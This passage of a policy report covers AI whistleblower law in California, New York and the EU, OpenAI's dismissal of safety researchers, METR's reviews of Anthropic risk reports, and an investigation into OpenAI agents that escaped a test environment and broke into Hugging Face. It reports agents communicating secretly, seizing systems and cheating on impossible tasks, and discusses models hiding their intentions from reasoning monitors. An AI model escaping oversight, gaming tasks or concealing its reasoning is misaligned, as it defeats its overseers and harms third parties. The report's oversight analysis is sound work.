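The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

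A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. The dispute over GPT-4o's persuasiveness would probably fall outside this definition, as would Meta's research on children.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating its legal duty to follow its published framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said the framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting on its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Because companies write these frameworks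 themselves and breaking one can now cost them money, they have a reason to keep their promises vague.

SB 53's strongest staff protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could no longer lawfully stop a safety tester from going to the attorney general.

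Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give the person who reported a monthly update and send quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. In 2022, OpenAI's directors had no such source and relied on Altman and chance to learn about safety approvals.

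If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The EPA's chemical assessors benefited from the same standard of proof.

Other staff can rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a superior. Devin Kim, an engineer dismissed by Elon Musk's company xAI, used that law to sue xAI and SpaceX, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which gives only his side.

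### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law but will not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also adopted California's revenue threshold.

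New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish a report by the time they release a model and to tell the state about safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The penalties also cover prohibited statements, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But the Act has no whistleblower section of its own, so staff must rely on the state's general labour law.

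In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

Signatories of the Code must test their models for the most serious risks and also have qualified outside evaluators test them. These evaluators should have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company, and the company should not control their conclusions. A company may skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The company still chooses the evaluator, and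 the Code does not specify how large a fee would make an evaluator financially dependent.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects a much wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. They can report to their employer or directly to an authority, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. This right comes close to the fourth request in the 2024 letter.

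The Code also lists signs that a company has a healthy attitude to risk. Two of them are reminding workers of the whistleblowing policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who tells the authorities about a serious risk.

### A deleted result

Suppose a manager deletes the earlier hypothetical finding of four successful break-ins in ten attempts from the system card before publication. The table applies if the finding relates to a catastrophic risk, or to what the EU calls a systemic risk.

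| Question | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should learn of the result? | The public, through a published summary | The public, through a published summary | The AI Office, through the company's full report |
| Who may report the deletion, and to whom? | Safety staff, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act; other staff under the older law | Employees, to a supervisor or public body under general labour law | Anyone who learned of it through work, to the employer or an authority |
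| What record must the company keep? | The original of any redacted text, for five years | The original of any redacted text | Documentation of its tests and safeguards, for at least ten years |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, the outcome depends on how the manager explains the deletion. A company may redact text to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. If the manager cuts the sentence without explanation, the company may argue that the law requires only a summary and that "some capability in limited settings" qualifies. The attorney general would then have to show that the wording was materially misleading, and the company could respond that the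 manager sincerely believed the test was unrealistic.

Leaving the result out of the full report to the regulator would break the European Code, but deleting it from the public system card might not, because the Code does not always require a public summary.

None of these rules clearly requires a company to keep the drafts of its system card or to record who changed them. The duty to keep redacted text helps only if the company admits to redacting something. An investigator a year later might find test logs showing four successes in ten and a published card that omits the result, with no record of who removed it or why. The EPA's inspector general could reconstruct such changes because the agency had saved its drafts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American audit firms to keep their working papers.

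The American penalties are also small. A $1 million fine in California is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to it, and delaying a launch could easily cost more. The European maximum is at least 15 times as high. In each case the company pays the fine rather than the manager, so the manager's own interest in meeting the launch date barely changes.

All three systems therefore depend heavily on a colleague who noticed the deletion and is willing to report it. A safety tester in San Francisco could send the evidence to the AI Office in Brussels, but might struggle to get European protection against an American employer. SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include foreign regulators.

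Staff also need to know what their own employer allows. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published its *AI Safety Index*, based on public documents and a survey of companies. The *AI Safety Index* graded seven companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after the press exposed the exit agreements. Outsiders cannot check an unpublished policy, even if it is a good one, and job applicants cannot compare it with a competitor's.

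The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, could fill some of these gaps, but it is still a proposal. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law or dangers to public safety. This would include some dangers that break no existing law, a gap that was the signatories' main complaint in 2024. Workers could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court to seek reinstatement and double their lost pay. No employment contract could waive these rights.

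### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* identified them as the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently voiced alarm in public. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

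Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that July. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

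Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that the company had been developing its policies for the investigation "in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He said board members and senior executives knew of this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

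An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting, and she said the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's new model designs to the press. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at the company had raised it with them.

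OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgave good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. A BBC report republished by KBC as *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* also said the BBC understood that safety concerns were not the reason for the firings.

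The two sides disagree most directly about whether the policies were clear. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a firm general rule on confidential information but no settled practice for an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, so outsiders cannot assess it. Employers often have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but here privacy also protects the company's account from scrutiny. The researchers also had an interest in describing their conduct as routine.

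Staff who stayed have to guess which contacts with outside experts are safe. Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. She also wrote that the three dismissed researchers were not the first. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, discussed in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had removed anything sensitive from a safety document and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. In his case too, the company said that raising concerns was not the reason.

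SB 53 might have given Korbak little protection even if everything he told METR was a safety warning. METR is a private nonprofit, and the law protects reports only to government authorities and to certain people within the company. The 2024 letter included a request for a channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but California's legislators left that out. An employee who talks to an outside evaluator therefore depends on the company's permission and the terms of the evaluator's contract.

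### Safety warnings that contain trade secrets

AI companies have good reason to guard their designs. Competitors would pay a great deal for them, and anyone who stole a dangerous model could remove its safeguards. If employees could hand over confidential material whenever they felt worried, companies would tell fewer of them about sensitive work, and safety teams might be among the first to lose access.

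In many cases an employee can describe a danger without revealing a secret. A tester can report that a model broke into a network in four out of ten attempts without explaining how the company trained it. This was harder with Balesni's subject, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. Warning that a new design would make this reasoning unreadable also reveals something about the design to competitors.

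The usual compromise is to let staff disclose secrets to someone who will keep them confidential. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That does not help someone who wants to report conduct that is dangerous but legal. The EU's directive likewise protects people who had reasonable grounds to think that revealing a secret was necessary to expose a violation. California exempts incident reports and whistleblowers' reports under SB 53 from its public-records law, which makes it safer to include sensitive details but also keeps the public from reading the reports.

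This compromise works only if the authority has experts who can judge what it receives and can get the rest of the evidence from the company. California's attorney general soon complained publicly that OpenAI would not provide that evidence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of "an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models, and told the public that it ran these tests under strict control.

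According to the state, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. Missing the signs would mean that its monitoring was poor, while ignoring them would mean that somebody saw them and carried on, and the warning did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

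Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. He also told the Associated Press that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

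Those replies conflict with the state's complaint less than they seem to. A company can give several briefings and still withhold the internal records that would show whether staff raised an alarm before July. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta sued under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and neither claim is based directly on SB 53. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so it may not meet SB 53's definitions of a catastrophe or a reportable incident, whereas the unfair-competition law covers any misleading business statement. The penalty under the unfair-competition law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works.

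The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Employees who do so can invoke SB 53 or the older whistleblower law, depending on their job and what they report. The state can also demand internal documents as the case proceeds. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow noted that a settlement before trial could prevent it.

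## Company risk reports and their outside reviewers, October 2025 to November 2026

A court can order OpenAI to hand over its internal records, but almost everyone else has to rely on the reports AI companies write about themselves. Since October 2025, Anthropic has let METR read fuller versions of some of its reports and publish criticism of them, so for a few documents outsiders can see roughly what the company first wrote, what a reviewer objected to, and what the company changed.

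### Who writes and approves the reports

Some of Anthropic's reports have named authors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's summer 2025 models carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help bring about a catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and Anthropic published it with the report. Readers can see from the review where colleagues disagreed, but Anthropic employs both the reviewers and the authors.

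Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. By November 2026 that officer was co-founder Sam McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic was planning to list its shares publicly that month. Founders usually own large stakes, so the executive in charge of the safety policy probably had a large financial interest in the listing.

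David Robinson oversaw the writing of OpenAI's launch reports until October 2026. Company leaders made the launch decisions, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's own experts review the outside testers' results, rate their severity and write the reports.

All three companies pay many staff partly in shares, so authors, internal reviewers and executives usually gain if a launch goes well. The link is probably weakest at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes most of its money from advertising. Medical journals ask authors to declare such interests, but system cards do not normally list anyone's shareholdings.

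### Who has the last word on outside findings

Many system cards also describe tests by outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute compared how companies handled the evaluators' findings for models released in 2025, relying largely on the companies' own documents and survey answers.

| Company | Who writes up outside findings for the company's report | May evaluators publish separately? |
|---|---|---|
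| Anthropic | The company writes its own summary | Yes, after the company reviews and possibly redacts the text |
| OpenAI | The company writes a summary, which evaluators check for factual accuracy, and has the final say | Yes, without approval if they test the released model independently; after company review if they tested it before release |
| Google DeepMind | Company experts write the reports internally | Not stated |

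All three companies therefore controlled the text of their own reports. OpenAI's evaluators could correct factual errors in the summary but not veto it, much like government scientists under the stronger integrity policies. Google DeepMind paid its evaluators and did not name them, so readers who doubted the summary could not ask them about it.

When an evaluator publishes its own report, readers can check the company's summary against it. METR published a full report on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed it. Lucas Sato, who worked on the evaluation at METR, said the public version left out details of written assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

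### The Preparedness dispute and David Robinson

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report to TNW, which added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

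Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately. OpenAI says these specialists all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. Whether this counts as disbanding a team depends partly on definition, and it matters less than whether a specialist with a bad result reports to someone who wants the launch to go ahead.

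TNW described the specialists as working inside the teams that ship the product, and reported that OpenAI had folded its safety organisation into research in July. Reporting to the head of safety gives them some protection, though less if that person answers to the executives who build the models. Analysts who sit beside the engineers may also notice problems sooner. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the company's "critical" threshold. At least one serious warning therefore reached people who could act on it soon after the change, although OpenAI did not say who made the decision.

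Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October, after three and a half years there. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so few people knew more about how OpenAI turned test results into published text. In his resignation essay, which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length, Robinson argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and needed the habits of nuclear plants and busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. He also thought nobody yet had the science to ensure that more capable models would behave well when unobserved.

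In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson does not accuse anyone of deleting, softening or falsifying findings in the reports he oversaw. His complaint that OpenAI sprints between launches concerns the testing that comes before a report, because rushed testers may miss problems. Mowshowitz says Robinson was the lead writer of the system card for OpenAI's Astra model, and considers the card full of alarming information. OpenAI was evidently willing to publish some bad news, but readers cannot tell what else the drafts contained.

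Joshua Achiam, who had worked with Robinson at OpenAI, called Robinson's main criticism "substantial and correct" and described him as sober and free of ideology. Achiam's support makes it harder to dismiss Robinson as a disgruntled employee, but Robinson's essay is still not evidence of tampering.

### METR's first review: checking the company's answers

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to NDTV, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It can therefore displease a company without losing funding, but it still needs companies to give it access.

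METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) officially began on 20 August, when Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft showing the passages Anthropic planned to redact. METR could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and soon received the internal stress-testing review. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm in writing. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that staff knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.

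Anthropic answered the checklist, though METR could not publish the answers. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to compare what staff believed with what the company had claimed. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview could reveal little beyond a crude falsehood.

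The written questions were more useful. If training penalises suspicious passages in a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions from monitors while still behaving badly. Anthropic first said its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

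An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that a misaligned model (one with goals its makers did not intend) would reveal its misalignment in its reasoning. Anthropic reviewed the text for confidential information and changed nothing.

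### Two versions of one review

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, covered a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the review, Anthropic sent METR a draft on 11 February 2026. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent its criticisms on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR updated its review the next day.

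METR published both versions on 12 March. The revisions had led it to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic's central argument had focused on dangers from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, although earlier training stages could also produce a misaligned model.

METR recommended that readers use the review of the February draft. That review shows what the company had been prepared to defend before an outsider objected, although the later one describes a better report. Publishing both gives readers part of an audit trail that a single review would not. At Arthur Andersen, by contrast, the file for a time showed only that Carl Bass had approved accounting he had opposed.

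Readers still could not see all of METR's evidence, because private messages from Anthropic had led it to drop or downgrade some criticisms. For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for anything that would reward seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4% of them and that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. This mostly reassured METR, which mentioned both facts in its review. In other cases, METR could say only that Anthropic had explained something.

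Anthropic could also veto the whole review, a power METR said it wanted to remove in future. The company's check led to only one change, in which METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about training. An unused veto can still make a reviewer cautious, and readers cannot tell from the text whether it did.

One of METR's criticisms concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had at first called this likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up.

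The follow-up may have cleared up honest misunderstandings. METR thought it might also have put pressure on the five, but was very uncertain how much. If Anthropic went back only to people who had said yes, the number of yes answers could only fall, whether or not anyone felt pressured. The sample was also so small that, even if the 16 had been chosen at random and nobody had changed an answer, zero yes answers would be compatible with about 17% of all staff saying yes.

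### A conclusion without enough evidence

In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development (R&D), in which models take over research themselves. METR found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low. It said that Anthropic's survey was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do the whole job.

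METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a research field suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. A reader who looked only at METR's verdict would have missed its criticism of that evidence. METR again published an original and an updated review and recommended the original.

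In March METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That record is reasonably good evidence about the model's abilities, because some of its many users would probably have noticed if it could replace researchers. It is much weaker evidence about hidden goals, which a model might not act on for months. Because the model was already public, the review also came too late to affect the launch.

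The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had asked for no comment on specific redactions, but that the report relied heavily on evidence that was never public, including internal tests and the survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company can keep a fact from readers without redacting anything, by leaving the fact out of the report.

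### Judging a redaction

In the 2025 review, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria. One redaction removed an estimate of "effective compute", which measures how much computation a model's training would have taken if training methods had stayed the same. Anthropic had used the estimate to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7.

| Criterion | What the reviewer asks | The effective-compute estimate |
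|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did the company remove, and how much? | A technical detail about how two generations of models differ, in a passage that the public report marks as redacted |
| Justification | Are the published reasons sound? | Yes, because the estimate could plausibly help competitors |
| Balance | Does the company's interest in secrecy reasonably outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes, but METR asked for a summary of what was missing, and Anthropic added one |
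| Materiality | Does the missing information matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | METR relied on it to assess the report's claims about the model's abilities |

The last two criteria conflict here. The estimate's importance was a reason to publish it, but METR thought the company had a good reason not to. Under the compromise, readers learned what kind of evidence existed but not the number. Because METR could not directly verify the estimate, it had to take the figure largely on trust from Anthropic, and readers had to trust METR's judgement of it.

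In March METR applied the same test to five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. None of the five redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions, but by November 2026 some redactions did.

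### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 contained a lot of unwelcome news. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that the company disclosed alarming information when it did not have to, but his approval assumed that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

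METR reviewed two parts of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could still veto the review, although METR had said seven months earlier that it wanted to end such vetoes. The company made no redactions, and its feedback did not change the conclusions.

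The second review caused more trouble. In the published report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

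METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. At that pace, a year of work achieves what used to take 23.6 months, compared with 24 months at exactly twice the old pace. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

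The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, roughly a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

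The August wording may have been an ordinary error of summary. Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so the sentence was defensible, though incomplete. The company also gave METR the private version, which would have been strange if it wanted to hide the caveat from everyone.

Sincere optimism fits the wording better. Someone who expected the threshold to be reached later could read an estimate just below two as confirmation, and ignore how easily the true figure might be above it. Anthropic in effect required proof that AI had doubled the pace, much as NASA's managers had required proof that the seals would fail. This puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because an early warning should go off while the evidence is still uncertain.

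Anthropic also had a conflict of interest. It was preparing to sell shares, and crossing a threshold can bring extra duties and awkward questions. But rapid progress also attracts investors, so the listing did not clearly favour the lower number. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down, which he would probably not have done if the company wanted to keep people from worrying about acceleration.

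Across METR's reviews, four of Anthropic's five doubtful statements made the risk look smaller: the first answer about training pressure, the survey total, the missing survey answer and the August wording. In the other direction, Anthropic told METR that problems with one sabotage test had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least four out of five would be reassuring about 19% of the time. Reviewers also look harder for overconfidence than for excessive alarm, so they are more likely to find reassuring errors. The pattern is consistent with optimism but too weak to establish it. Saved drafts showing who removed the caveat, and what reason they gave, would be better evidence about motive.

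### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

On the day it published that review, METR also released a larger study of how fast Anthropic was moving. Over 11 weeks the company had given it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and about 15 interviews with staff, although it withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

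Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the increase probably came from AI doing research, though other causes had played a large part in late 2025. The estimate included models that came after the August report's cut-off date, so it does not by itself prove the August figure wrong.

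METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

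Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave a fuller defence in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right choice.

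The safety argument is serious, because if AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing the causes could spread the danger. But there is also a commercial argument for the same deletions, so readers cannot tell which argument led to a particular one. McCandlish had an interest in both, as head of the safety policy and as a founder of a company about to sell shares. His argument applies better to a training method, which could help a competitor, than to the August caveat about exceeding a factor of two, which described only how fast Anthropic might be going.

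By METR's own criteria, the November 2026 redactions differed greatly from those of 2025. In 2025, METR considered only a few of the redacted details material, and Anthropic at least told readers what kind of evidence it had withheld. The 2026 redactions included most of what had persuaded the evaluators. Brinsa points out that METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

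That judgement was uncertain. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other specialists might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they could not see it. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and he suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

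## The Hugging Face investigation, July and August 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behavior. METR's reviews of Anthropic had mostly started from reports Anthropic had written. This time outsiders read the raw records, but OpenAI still influenced which records they read, which questions they answered and what they could publish.

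OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself. On 21 July the company admitted that its agents were responsible. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. METR was meanwhile arguing that AI companies should log such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations, according to The Decoder. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced the joint assessment and said that METR and Redwood would publish its terms, scope and findings.

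### What OpenAI decided

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they took no payment from OpenAI, but that it let them use about $400,000 worth of its models' computing time for free.

OpenAI had the investigation cover the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to a shared internal service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates are sensible for studying that attack, but they exclude the agents' unauthorised communication during training, which began in May, and their takeover of part of OpenAI's own research systems, which set off the alarm on 19 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

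The agreement listed seven questions, six of them close to questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. A "yes" would suit OpenAI, because other researchers had designed the test. The question was still fair, and the answer was partly yes. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be broken into as intended, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

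METR had also wanted such investigations to establish whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement excluded these questions, along with the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation, although they matter more than the questions it covered. Readers usually find it hard to tell when an investigation's scope is narrow, but here the investigators listed what they had not been allowed to cover.

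The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too.

### How the investigators got more transcripts

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, for a visit that was meant to last two days. When the investigators asked for a broader selection, it added about 200, making roughly 285. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in, which is a reasonable way to reconstruct an attack but can miss agents that did something nobody thought to search for. The full contents of the message board the agents had used to communicate arrived late on the last day.

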